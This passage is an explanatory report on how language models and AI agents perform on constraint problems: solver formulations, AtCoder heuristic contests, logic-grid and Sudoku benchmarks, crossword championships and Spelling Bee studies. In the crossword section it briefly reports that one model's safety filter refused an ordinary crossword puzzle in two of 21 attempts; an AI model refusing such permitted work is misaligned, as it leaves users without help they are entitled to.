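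Rewarding one model during training for satisfying constraints raised its share on the 30-point grid from 10.6% to 24.6%, but lowered it on the 14-point grid from 3.9% to 1.4%. These equations are nonlinear, and solvers normally handle them by repeated numerical approximation, so the task tests mental arithmetic at least as much as reasoning. Bernier and colleagues tested no frontier models, so we can infer little from their results about what current ones could do.

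### Translating a problem for a solver

In practice, there is seldom a reason to forbid tools. MIT's *Researchers teach LLMs to solve complex planning challenges* gives the example of a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them light or dark at two sites and ships the coffee to three shops. The company wants the cheapest way to meet a 23% rise in demand.

To translate this for a solver, a model first has to choose the variables. One natural choice is six quantities of beans (from each supplier to each site), four quantities of roasted coffee (light and dark at each site) and twelve shipments (each roast from each site to each shop), or 22 variables in all. Next come the constraints, for example:

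beans from supplier 1 to site A + beans from supplier 1 to site B ≤ capacity of supplier 1

light coffee from site A to shop 1 + light coffee from site B to shop 1 ≥ 1.23 × old demand for light coffee at shop 1

There are three constraints of the first kind and six of the second. Two more prevent a site from roasting more beans than it receives, and four prevent it from shipping more of a roast than it makes. Finally, the model writes the total cost as a formula. The solver then finds a plan, which will be the cheapest possible as long as the formal statement is right.

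The statement above is still wrong because it allows negative quantities. A solver could "save" unlimited money by sending a negative amount along an expensive route and making up the difference on a cheap one. No manager would think to mention that quantities can't be negative, so the model has to supply that rule. The MIT framework therefore has the model review the solver's plan and correct the formulation if the plan makes no sense. The framework, described in *Planning Anything with Rigor* (2024), has separate stages for defining the problem, formulating it, writing the code and assessing the result. It succeeded 85% of the time across nine kinds of planning problem, compared with 39% for the best alternative method.

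*DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tested translation on a wider range of problems, 164 in all, from Sudoku to bus scheduling. Seven models wrote programs that a solver then ran. Half the problems have 13 variables or fewer, although the largest has 716. Models did better in Python than in MiniZinc, a language designed for constraint problems, probably because they have seen far more Python. The best first-attempt results were 75.0% in Python and 57.3% in MiniZinc.

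The researchers then had each model write ten programs per problem and kept one that gave the most common answer. The model reviewed this program and its output for up to ten rounds. GPT-5.1's score rose from 70% to 91%. Of the 15 problems it still got wrong, 13 had programs with a fault in the formulation, such as a missing or mistaken constraint. Such faults are more dangerous than a crash because the solver can return a valid answer to a different problem, and the user may not notice.

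A program can give the correct answer even if it formulates the problem incorrectly. Michailidis and colleagues had several sets of data for 23 of the problems, and they ran each program on sets that the model had not seen. The best models solved 18 of the 23 with the data in the prompt, but only 14 when tested on all the sets. Some programs treated a detail of the example, such as the size of a table, as a fixed part of the problem.

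Many of these problems come from public collections that also include correct formulations. In *When Words Change the Model*, Pellegrino and Mauro (2025) examined how much models depend on having seen the problems before. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to formulate Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a standard library of constraint problems. Each problem appeared in its original wording, in a new setting, and in the new setting with a distracting sentence added. Out of 33 attempts at each version, the models formulated the right problem 30 times with the original wording, 22 times in the new setting, and 10 times with the distracting sentence.

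In one problem, a factory has to schedule cars with different optional features, and each type of car has its own production target. All three models formulated this correctly. When the problem was reworded to be about knapsacks with different accessories, all three replaced the separate targets with a single total. The models still formulated Sudoku correctly when chess queens with different garments replaced the digits, but an instruction to "maximise" the number of garments led all three to treat it as an optimisation problem.

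The knapsack failure is good evidence that the models relied on a familiar text. The distracting sentences are weaker evidence, because some of them arguably changed the problem. If a client asks to maximise something, a human consultant may well do so too. Another distracting sentence was a request to minimise unused space in a layout that should have none, so even a "wrong" formulation could lead to a correct layout. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge they cannot guarantee that all their versions are equivalent. As with the disguised planning tasks, there are no human results for comparison. GPT-4 was already old at the time, and each model had only one attempt.

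The models usually ignored the distraction when the text contained an explicit mathematical definition. Another remedy is to show the model a solved example with a similar structure. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ConstraintLLM*, trained an open model to write constraint programs and gave it examples that used the same types of constraint, even if the story was different, so a factory schedule could serve as a guide to a nurse roster. On 140 industrial-style problems, its accuracy was about twice that of other methods.

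### Helping the solver search, and writing a new one

A solver can take hours even when the problem is formulated correctly. Experts sometimes speed up the search by adding extra rules called streamlining constraints. In *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models*, Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose these rules for seven kinds of problem. A solver tried each proposal on 15 small examples. After ten minutes, the system kept the three that worked best together and ran them in parallel with the original formulation on problems that normally took between ten minutes and two hours. For three of the seven kinds, some runs cut the solving time by 98% or more.

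The most effective proposals were sometimes almost trivial. One problem asks for a colouring of points in which no specified group is all one colour and the colours occur about equally often. The best proposal was to state that the numbers of points of each colour add up to the total. This is obvious to a person, but the formulation did not include it, and adding it let the solver rule out many partial colourings sooner.

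Another proposal concerned golfers who play in groups every week and should never share a group with the same person twice. It fixed the groups for the first week. Since the golfers are interchangeable, this only excludes schedules that match a remaining one except for the golfers' names. With nine golfers in three groups, the solver considers one way to fill that week instead of 1,680.

Other proposals risked ruling out valid solutions. For a card game called Black Hole, the most useful one set the 26th variable to 26. It gave the fastest solution on 60% of the test problems but made 32% of them impossible to solve, so the original formulation has to run alongside it. The model makes a good guess about where solutions lie, and the solver tests that guess. The guesses remained about as good when Voboril and colleagues disguised the problems with a new story, but became worse when arbitrary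 labels replaced the names, so the models did use the meaning of the words.

A model can also propose solutions for a conventional search program to start from. *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a small model that does this, trained only to fit one network inside another. It reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.2, so narrow training can evidently matter more than general ability.

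In the most recent work, the model writes the search program itself. *FrontierOR* (2026) compared model-written programs with carefully checked Gurobi baselines on large problems. Most of the programs ran, but they had difficulty meeting all the constraints and finding good solutions as the problems grew.

Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, obtained much better results with newer models. They used Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models write, run and revise code for hours. The agents could use open-source tools but no commercial solver. In some sessions, the researchers supplied goals, feedback and papers but wrote no solver code.

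One of the problems has 100 jobs that must each pass through 1,000 machines in a set order. The shortest known schedule took 533,080 time units, and earlier work had proved that none could take less than 522,298. A solver written by an agent found a schedule that takes 525,515, at most 0.6% above the optimum. The same program, unchanged, improved on the best known schedules for all ten problems of this type. When the solvers ran for equal time on the same computer, its schedules were 0% to 1.8% above the proven lower bound, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for IBM's CP Optimizer and 2.4% to 4.4% for Hexaly, another commercial solver.

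These commercial solvers have to handle almost any scheduling problem, whereas the agents wrote programs for particular types. A human specialist who wrote such a program might also beat the solvers, but Albrecht and colleagues did not test this. They came closest to comparing the agents with people on a harder version of the problem, in which two robots carry the jobs between machines. Researchers have published at least eight specialised search methods for this version since 2021. The agent-written solver beat every valid published result on seven of the ten main test problems. Four of the published values cannot be achieved with the available data, because they are below a new lower bound.

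The agents did not win everywhere. On a second group of robot problems, where machining takes much longer than transport, CP Optimizer remained ahead.

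## Programming contests for hard optimisation problems

The agent-written schedulers at the end of the last section beat commercial software and published records, but no specialist worked on the same problems in the same hours. Programming contests provide that comparison. Expert programmers and an AI system get the same new problem at the same moment, and the organisers score both by the same rules. The Japanese company AtCoder runs one of the largest series for optimisation problems, the AtCoder Heuristic Contests. (A heuristic is a method that usually finds good solutions but does not guarantee the best one.)

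### What the contestants write

Each contest sets one problem that is too large for anyone to solve optimally. Contestants have about four hours in the short format and one to two weeks in the long one. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery problem in which each order has a pick-up point and a drop-off point on a map. Contestants had to select 50 of 1,000 orders and find a short route that started and ended at the depot and reached each pick-up before the matching drop-off. Shorter routes scored better. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* estimates that there are roughly 10^200 combinations.

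As in job-shop scheduling, doing one job at a time always gives a feasible solution, and the difficulty lies in making it short.

Contestants submit a program that searches for a route. AtCoder's computers run it on 50 to 300 maps that the contestants have not seen, and in the delivery contest it had two seconds for each map. An AI system competes in the same way, with the language model reading the problem and writing the program. A win therefore shows that the model is skilled at designing a search method, but not that it can fit 50 deliveries together by reasoning alone.

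Contestants can keep submitting better programs until time runs out. In long contests, AtCoder bases the final ranking on a separate, larger set of hidden maps, so a program gains nothing by happening to suit the maps used during the contest.

### Simulated annealing on a ring road

Many of the winning programs use simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. Suppose a courier's depot is at kilometre 0 of a 10 km ring road. A bakery is at kilometre 2 and its customer at 4, and a florist is at kilometre 6 and its customer at 8. The courier can drive in either direction but must visit each shop before its customer. The program starts with the route florist, flower customer, bakery, bread customer. Including the trips from and to the depot, this route is 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 4 = 16 km long.

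The simplest way to improve a route is to swap two neighbouring stops and keep the change if the route gets shorter. This route has three possible swaps. Two put a customer before the shop, and the third lengthens the route to 20 km. A program that accepts only improvements therefore stops at 16 km, although the best route is 10 km.

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse. The program always accepts a shorter route, and accepts a longer one with

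probability = e^(−increase in length / temperature)

where the temperature is a number that the program gradually lowers. At a temperature of 4, it accepts an increase of 4 km with a probability of e^(−1), or 37%. The search can then continue like this:

| Step | Order of stops | Length | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | florist, flower customer, bakery, bread customer | 16 km | |
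| 1 | florist, bakery, flower customer, bread customer | 20 km | accepts with a probability of 37% |
| 2 | bakery, florist, flower customer, bread customer | 16 km | accepts |
| 3 | bakery, florist, bread customer, flower customer | 14 km | accepts |
| 4 | bakery, bread customer, florist, flower customer | 10 km | accepts |

The program picks its swaps at random, so it may also end up back at the route it started from and have to try again. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer swaps that make the route longer. At a temperature of 1, the probability of accepting the extra 4 km is only 1.8%. The program stores the best route it has found and outputs it at the end.

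This example has only six feasible routes, so listing them all would be quicker. Listing 10^200 combinations is impossible, but a fast program can still try millions of changes in two seconds. Contestants compete over which changes the program tries, how quickly it calculates the new score and how fast the temperature falls.

### ALE-Bench

Imajuku and colleagues at AtCoder and the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI turned 40 past contests into a test for AI systems. They convert a system's rank in each contest into a performance figure much like a chess rating. The figure usually lies between 0 and 3,500, and the human average is 1,260.

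Models did poorly when they wrote a program without refining it. The best, OpenAI's o3, averaged 1,044. Models improved by more than 400 points when they had four hours to revise their programs after seeing test scores. In that setting, o4-mini reached 1,520, which would put it in the top 22% of contestants.

AtCoder's rating system would have put o4-mini in the top 12%, but that rating depends mainly on a contestant's best results, and bad ones hardly lower it. People with similar ratings reached a performance of 1,600 in 56% of contests, while o4-mini did so in 33%. The model had slightly more excellent results than these people and many more mediocre ones. Imajuku and colleagues therefore recommend judging AI systems by their average performance, and the same caution applies to any report that an AI system won a single contest.

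ALE-Agent, a system built around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tested on ten of the problems. Adding advice on standard techniques, including simulated annealing, raised its average from 1,167 to 1,264. Letting it develop about 1,000 programs in parallel raised the average to 1,879, in the top 7%. The cost per problem rose from $11 to $100. Most of the improvement evidently came from making more attempts.

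ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on problems from short contests and 1,474 on problems from long ones. Imajuku and colleagues think people use the extra time to devise more sophisticated methods, which are harder for AI to match. This may be right, but the agent had four hours on every problem, while people in long contests had one or two weeks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent could do with two weeks.

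The problems were public, so a model might have seen good solutions in training. But no model did noticeably worse on contests held after its training data ended. One of AtCoder's organisers checked the 12 best programs from the four-hour test and found none that closely resembled a contestant's.

### From second place to first

Live contests remove the doubt about training data, because the problem is new to everyone. These are the main optimisation contests that AI systems have entered in real time:

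| Contest | Time allowed | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 47, May 2025 | 4 hours | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | 21st of more than 1,000 |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI model | 2nd, behind one of 12 people |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 58, December 2025 | 4 hours | Sakana AI's ALE-Agent | 1st, ahead of 804 people |
| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | 2 days | OpenAI system | 1st, ahead of 12 people |

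ALE-Agent placed 154th in one contest and 21st in the next. In the second contest, an early version of its program ranked 82nd, and the agent rose mainly by letting its simulated annealing try more kinds of changes to a solution. Sakana AI admits that the agent sometimes failed to fix its own bugs and kept working on parts of the program that hardly affected the score.

AtCoder invites its strongest contestants to Tokyo each year for the World Tour Finals. OpenAI sponsored the 2025 event and entered a model. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model ran for ten hours without human help. It led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. He said he was "barely alive" by the end. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025) gives the final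 scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for the model, a margin of 9.5%.

Five months later, ALE-Agent won an ordinary four-hour contest. The task was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. The hard part was choosing early which machines to build up. Once a plan is built around that choice, small changes rarely lead to a better strategy, just as no single swap could improve the 16 km route. The agent's program therefore also made large changes, rebuilding whole stretches of the plan at once. According to Sakana AI, the problem's author had expected contestants to choose the overall strategy first and use simulated annealing only for the details. The runner-up, a programmer known as yosupo, also made large changes.

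ALE-Agent won the contest, but its results across the series up to then corresponded to 66th place among active contestants.

### The 2026 finals

OpenAI's system competed against 12 people in the 2026 World Tour Finals. AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Heuristic_English* (2026) lists the human finalists with ratings from 2,904 to 3,332, well above the 2,592 that Sakana AI had calculated for ALE-Agent. Dębiak was not among them. One finalist gave their aim for the event as "Not letting AI win". According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), anyone who came first and beat the system would receive 600,000 yen on top of the first prize.

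Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won clearly, even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If the guess is right, the system's advantage is finding good methods much sooner, and people might have reached the same score eventually.

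OpenAI's system also won the algorithm division of the finals, where programs must solve each problem exactly. It solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The system scored 8,300 points and the best person scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). An OpenAI researcher said during the contest that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

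The International Olympiad in Informatics is another contest with exact solutions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The system worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The olympiad is for secondary-school students, so the AtCoder finals are stronger evidence of how models compare with experts.

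AI systems therefore lead in optimisation contests of up to two days, and OpenAI holds the most important title. Their lead is less certain in contests of one or two weeks, where the evidence comes from the much weaker models of 2025. The finals are the best support so far for the claim that language models beat people at problems with many constraints, because the contestants were among the best in the world, the problem was new, and the same rules applied to everyone. The finals don't test the part of the claim about large amounts of relevant data, since a contest problem is a short text that any finalist can read in minutes.

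### AI entries in two other contests

The yearly SAT Competition ranks solvers for the yes-or-no formulas described in the first section. In 2026 it added a track for solvers tuned by AI, and an entry could win only by outperforming the best solver made without AI. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won one of the track's categories, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). Its system repeatedly rewrote parts of a solver's code and kept the versions that ran better. The system competed with people only indirectly, through software that human specialists had developed over decades.

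ISUCON, a Japanese contest, gives teams eight hours to make a web service run as fast as possible. One of the organisers, whywaita (2026), explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that they placed no limits on AI and packed more into the problem than in earlier years because they expected contestants to use it. The winning entry, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, ran for the full eight hours without intervention. But its human developer had spent more than three months preparing the software that directed the model, which laiso (2026) considers the real achievement in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*. Other teams also relied heavily on AI, so the result does not show how people would have done without it.

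### Equal clocks and unequal budgets

In the AtCoder contests, every finished program gets the same running time. The AI systems use their extra computing power beforehand, to write and test programs. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while ALE-Agent can produce hundreds or thousands of candidates. In the finals, contestants must wait at least five minutes between submissions, which limits them to about 120 in ten hours, but they can test programs on their own inputs in the meantime.

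The 2026 finals also stopped accepting submissions between ten at night and eight in the morning. If OpenAI's system kept working while the finalists slept, it had up to ten more hours than they did.

ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to win the four-hour contest. The calls cost about $1,300, or $325 an hour. Many expert programmers would charge less, but a company hiring one could not know beforehand which of the 804 people in the contest would do best.

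The number of attempts matters when judging whether a system has better ideas than an expert, though not to a company that just needs a good delivery plan by the evening. Two specialists who examined ALE-Agent's winning entry emphasised different things. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought people had still done better at building the initial plan, and credited the win to an overwhelming number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests, was struck that the agent had gone beyond what Nochide had anticipated. The two views are compatible, because a good idea found on the thousandth attempt still has to be recognised as good, though in these contests that recognition comes largely from the score.

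AtCoder limits how much its human contestants may use language models. In *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025), it objects to entries with minimal human involvement in which "outcomes are driven primarily by computational resources". From June 2025, contestants could still ask a chatbot for ideas or code, but they could not leave an agent to improve a program by itself. Some of the 804 people whom ALE-Agent beat in December 2025 may therefore have had help from a language model.

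The distinction soon became hard to maintain. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* notes that some ordinary chat services had begun to test and improve programs repeatedly after a single request. In August 2026 the company banned conversational AI from its short heuristic contests and allowed only approved tools that complete code as a person types (AtCoder, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026). Human results in short contests since then are a cleaner baseline for any AI system that enters.

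## Logic grids, Sudoku variants and word puzzles

In the programming contests, the model writes a program that searches for the solution. Most puzzle tests forbid this. The model has to produce the finished grid from the rules, so a correct answer is better evidence that it can fit constraints together itself. Unlike timetables and delivery routes, puzzles are normally designed to have exactly one solution.

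### Three houses and four clues

Eva, Ivo and Una live in a row of three houses, numbered from left to right. One of them drinks coffee, one milk and one tea. There are four clues:

1. The tea drinker lives next door to Eva.
2. Ivo drinks milk.
3. The tea drinker does not live in the middle house.
4. The tea drinker lives somewhere to the left of the milk drinker.

There are six ways to order the people and six ways to assign the drinks, which gives 6 × 6 = 36 possible answers. The first two clues determine who drinks what. The tea drinker lives next door to Eva, so it cannot be Eva, and Ivo drinks milk, so Una drinks tea and Eva drinks coffee. Una therefore lives next to Eva, and since Una is not in the middle house, Eva is.

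Suppose the solver now guesses that Ivo lives in house 1. Una then gets house 3 and the grid is full, but her tea is to the right of Ivo's milk, which breaks the fourth clue. The solver has to backtrack and put Ivo in house 3 instead, which satisfies all the clues.

The guess was avoidable. Clues 3 and 4 together put the tea in house 1, because it can't be in the middle and the milk must be somewhere to its right. In larger puzzles, choosing a good place to start can save a lot of searching.

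### How size and search affect logic-grid scores

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 puzzles of this type, with two to six houses and two to six attributes such as name, drink and hobby. With N houses and M attributes, the number of possible answers is

(N!)^M

where N! is the number of orders in which N things can stand. The smallest puzzles have four possible answers and the largest about 1.4 × 10^17. A model had to fill in every cell correctly to get credit for a puzzle. The table gives the percentage solved by five models, of which the first three are reasoning models.

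| Model | Under 1,000 possible answers | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | Over 10 billion | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 | 71.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |

A puzzle with many possible answers can still be easy if the clues lead straight to the solution. Lin and colleagues therefore also ran the Z3 solver on each puzzle and counted how often it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 contradictions, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens of reasoning per contradiction. Beyond about 30 contradictions, its reasoning stopped getting longer. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that searches, but only up to a limit.

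GPT-4o wrote only about 540 tokens per puzzle, a tenth as many as o1-preview. When it attempted each puzzle 128 times, it solved 69.1% of them at least once. But choosing an answer by majority vote solved only 37.6%, and asking the model to check its own work barely helped. The model often produced a correct solution but couldn't identify it, although a short program could have done so by testing each grid against the clues.

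Random 3-SAT tests search more directly because there are no stories to interpret, and the experimenter can set the density of constraints to the level where search is hardest. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* reports this test on DeepSeek-R1 and several other models. All of them were much less accurate on the hard formulas, which suggests that they had relied partly on statistical shortcuts that work only on easy ones. Only R1 showed signs of having learned a search procedure. A drop in accuracy on the hard formulas doesn't prove that a model isn't searching, though. Solvers also need the most computation on these formulas, so a model with a limited number of tokens will run out on them first.

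Published logic-grid scores are out of date. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top entry on ZebraLogic's official leaderboard in June 2026 was still o3-mini, a model from January 2025, with 91.7%. Current frontier models would probably score higher.

Skaisgiris and colleagues did better than this entry with a much smaller open model, Devstral Small 2, by having it translate the clues for a solver. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so if the solver finds none, the model must have made some clue too strict, and if it finds several, some clue is too weak. In either case, the model tries again. The system solved 97.9% of the puzzles. With another small model, gpt-oss-20b, it solved 84.75% of 400 new puzzles that were far larger, with up to 10^46 candidate answers each.

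The same study found that a version of Qwen3 trained to reason scored 35.5% without a solver, while a version trained to follow instructions scored 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may confuse the model. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning version may often have run out of tokens before it could answer, since they cut off its answers at 4,096 tokens and the o1 models had needed more than 5,000 on average.

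Irrelevant clues can also make these puzzles harder. When *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) added five of them to logic grids with four houses and five attributes, o3-mini's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points (±7). The claim that models excel with plenty of data refers to relevant data, which in practice someone has to separate from the rest. Newer models may be better at this, and irrelevant clues would probably lower people's accuracy too.

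### Sudoku with new rules

The rules of ordinary Sudoku never change, so a model can learn the standard techniques from its training text. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses 100 puzzles, most of which add their own rules. In some, the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base. In another, the solver must find a rat's path through a maze of teleporters. Many of the grids start empty, which makes early guessing almost useless. According to Sakana AI (2025), solvers have to decide what method to use before they attempt the puzzle.

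Setters usually build in a "break-in", a deduction that gives the first digits. One of the easier puzzles, Ascension, combines arrows with a rule that equal digits may not be a chess knight's move apart. These rules force the digit in each of several circles to reappear on the arrow of the next. A digit on an arrow is smaller than the one in its circle, so the digits must increase along a chain of five circles. The second circle must equal the sum of three digits, and only 6 is large enough for that while leaving 7, 8 and 9 for the three circles after it. An expert found this argument in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon started guessing, and none of the models tested made any progress.

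The best model in that first round, o3-mini, solved 14 of the 100 puzzles when it had to give the whole solution at once. It solved 11 of the 15 smallest puzzles, which had four-by-four grids, but only two of the 70 full-sized ones. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5 had the highest score on the full-sized grids, with 18 of the 70 solved (25.7%). OpenAI had already released newer models by then, so this figure is a minimum for what language models can do now.

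There is no human solve rate for the same 100 puzzles. The hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel about such puzzles, helped select them. According to Seely and colleagues, a typical puzzle on the channel takes the hosts about an hour, and some take more than three. All but the best experts may fail to solve the hardest puzzles in the set. Top solvers would therefore probably score higher than the models tested so far, but an average person might well score lower than GPT-5.

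Seely and colleagues did not allow tools, because a solver can complete a puzzle like Ascension without finding the break-in. The restriction tests whether the model can find a short argument that makes a long search unnecessary, which human experts are good at.

Models have improved quickly but unevenly on ordinary Sudoku. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) used Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard grids with the usual rules. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each solved none of 200 puzzles. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 27 of 50 (54%), writing about 51,000 tokens per puzzle, which cost about a dollar. It reached the output limit in 14 of its 23 failures. The same model solved all 50 hard "Snowflake" puzzles in another set, but only 26% of a set of mazes.

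In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) examined how much models gain from being able to check their moves. The test's 300 puzzles cover 20 types, most less familiar than Sudoku, and come from a Japanese website where people share puzzles but seldom publish solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of them without reasoning and 27.0% with reasoning set to the maximum.

On a smaller set, Waugh let models make one move at a time and ask a program which rule, if any, the current grid broke. GPT-5.2's score rose from 20.2% to 56.0% on the same puzzles. Many of its single-attempt failures must therefore have come from mistakes it could correct once it knew about them. These step-by-step attempts cost about $10 each, and the longest by any model lasted more than 14 hours.

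Results varied widely by puzzle type. At least one model solved every norinori puzzle, but the best result on three other types was 6.7%. The number of moves in the solution predicted difficulty poorly. A measure of how much the solution can be compressed, which reflects how regular it is, predicted difficulty about four times as well.

### Crosswords: meaning, wordplay and crossing letters

Solving a crossword takes knowledge as well as constraint satisfaction. Each answer must fit its clue, have the right length and agree with the answers that cross it. In British cryptic crosswords, the clue contains two constraints: a definition, and wordplay that produces the same word. In "Tune in to silent broadcast" (six letters), "tune in" is the definition, and "broadcast", in the sense of "scatter", means that the letters of "silent" should be rearranged. They make "listen", but also "enlist",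 "tinsel" and "inlets". Only "listen" fits the definition. It is also the only one with S as its third letter, so a crossing answer that supplied that S would rule out the others too.

Crossing answers help solvers less in cryptic crosswords than in American ones. Every letter in an American grid belongs to two answers, and software has achieved superhuman results in tournaments by listing candidate words and searching for a combination that fits the grid. In the cryptic crosswords of the London *Times*, 40% to 50% of each answer's letters have no crossing answer, so a solver has to understand the wordplay.

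*Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that beat every human competitor at the *Times* Crossword Championship in October 2026, though it took part outside the official standings. Three language models work on individual clues while a fourth, GPT-6 Astra, attempts the whole grid. The system locks in answers that models agree on and uses their letters to retry the remaining clues. Dictionary searches help fill any gaps.

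Darmok solved all seven championship puzzles, with 210 clues, without an error. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while Liam Hughes, the human champion, took 10 minutes 5 seconds. The fastest human finalist took 8 minutes 9 seconds but made one mistake, and the rules rank any grid with a mistake below all the perfect ones.

The system won mainly on speed, since 60 of the 113 human contestants also answered all 90 clues correctly in the qualifying round. It had an obvious advantage because it sent out many clues at once, while a person reads them one after another. In the first two rounds it also worked on three puzzles simultaneously, but it was still faster than everyone else when Chatterjee added up its three times.

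Most of the system was unnecessary for a typical puzzle. In later tests, GPT-6 Astra received each championship puzzle in a single prompt and solved all seven perfectly in each of three attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes 32 seconds. Claude Fable 5 produced perfect grids in 19 of 21 attempts, and a safety filter refused the puzzle in the other two. The extra models are useful mainly as backups. Google's service slowed down during the live final, and the other models supplied more than half of the answers.

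Mark Goodliffe, a 14-time champion who also made one mistake in the final, is one of the hosts who helped choose the Sudoku-Bench puzzles. Language models have beaten him at crosswords, but the best models still had trouble with his channel's kind of Sudoku in the latest published scores. A large vocabulary and a memory of typical clues help with every crossword, but memory helps much less with a Sudoku that has new rules.

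Darmok did worse on Mephisto, a series of harder puzzles with obscure words. It answered 97.2% of the clues correctly but completed only five of ten grids without a mistake.

### Finding words from seven letters

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players find as many words as they can from seven letters. Players may repeat letters, but every word must have at least four letters and include the centre letter. If the letters are A, C, D, I, L, O and T, with T in the centre, "data" and "total" are allowed but "cold" is not.

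The study covered 58 daily puzzles from the summer of 2025, with results from 10,000 human players for each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini and five Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, tested across 39 configurations. GPT-5-mini did best, finding 68% of the words on the official lists, and the largest Qwen3 model found 23%.

People found 69% of the words with seven or more letters. Their success rate was only about 1.3 times as high for four-letter words, which implies about 90%, so their overall average must have been higher than GPT-5-mini's 68%. Between the shortest and longest words, the models' success rates fell by a factor of 1.5 for the best model and more than 71 for the weakest. Small models found as few as 0.3% of the long words.

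The human players had some advantages. The game offers optional hints, including the number of words of each length that start with each letter, and people who play it are probably better at it than average. The models got no hints and had to produce their list in one go. None was a frontier model, even at the time. So the result is better evidence that people and models find different words difficult than that people are still ahead.

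This difference is clearest in some common words that the models missed. About 91% of people found "data", but the models found it in only about 6% of attempts. They also did badly on "papa", "ammo" and "illicit". No model used a forbidden letter in its final answer, so the models could apply the rule, but they failed to think of many words that satisfied it.

Tuck and Verma suggest that models assign a low probability to words with unusual letter patterns when there is no sentence to prompt them, and that models lose track of the letters in longer words. The second idea is harder to reconcile with the models' perfect record of avoiding forbidden letters, unless they left out any long word when they were uncertain of its letters.

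Tokenisation is another possible cause. Models read text as tokens, and a common word may be a single token, so the model has to have learned which letters it contains. Longer words usually consist of more tokens. In Qwen3's system, four-letter words averaged 1.6 tokens and words of ten or more letters averaged 2.6. The drop with word length might therefore have come from the number of tokens rather than the number of letters.

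To separate the effects of letter count and token count, Tuck and Verma calculated how strongly each correlated with success with the other held constant. For the Qwen3 models, which all split words into tokens the same way, the correlation was −0.40 for letter count and almost zero for token count, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the drop. But all the models tested read tokens, so the study can't show how well a model that read individual letters would do.

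### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a paper by Apple researchers called *The Illusion of Thinking* started a wide argument about whether reasoning models reason at all. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step, and found that accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has

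2^n − 1 moves

so seven discs take 127 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767.

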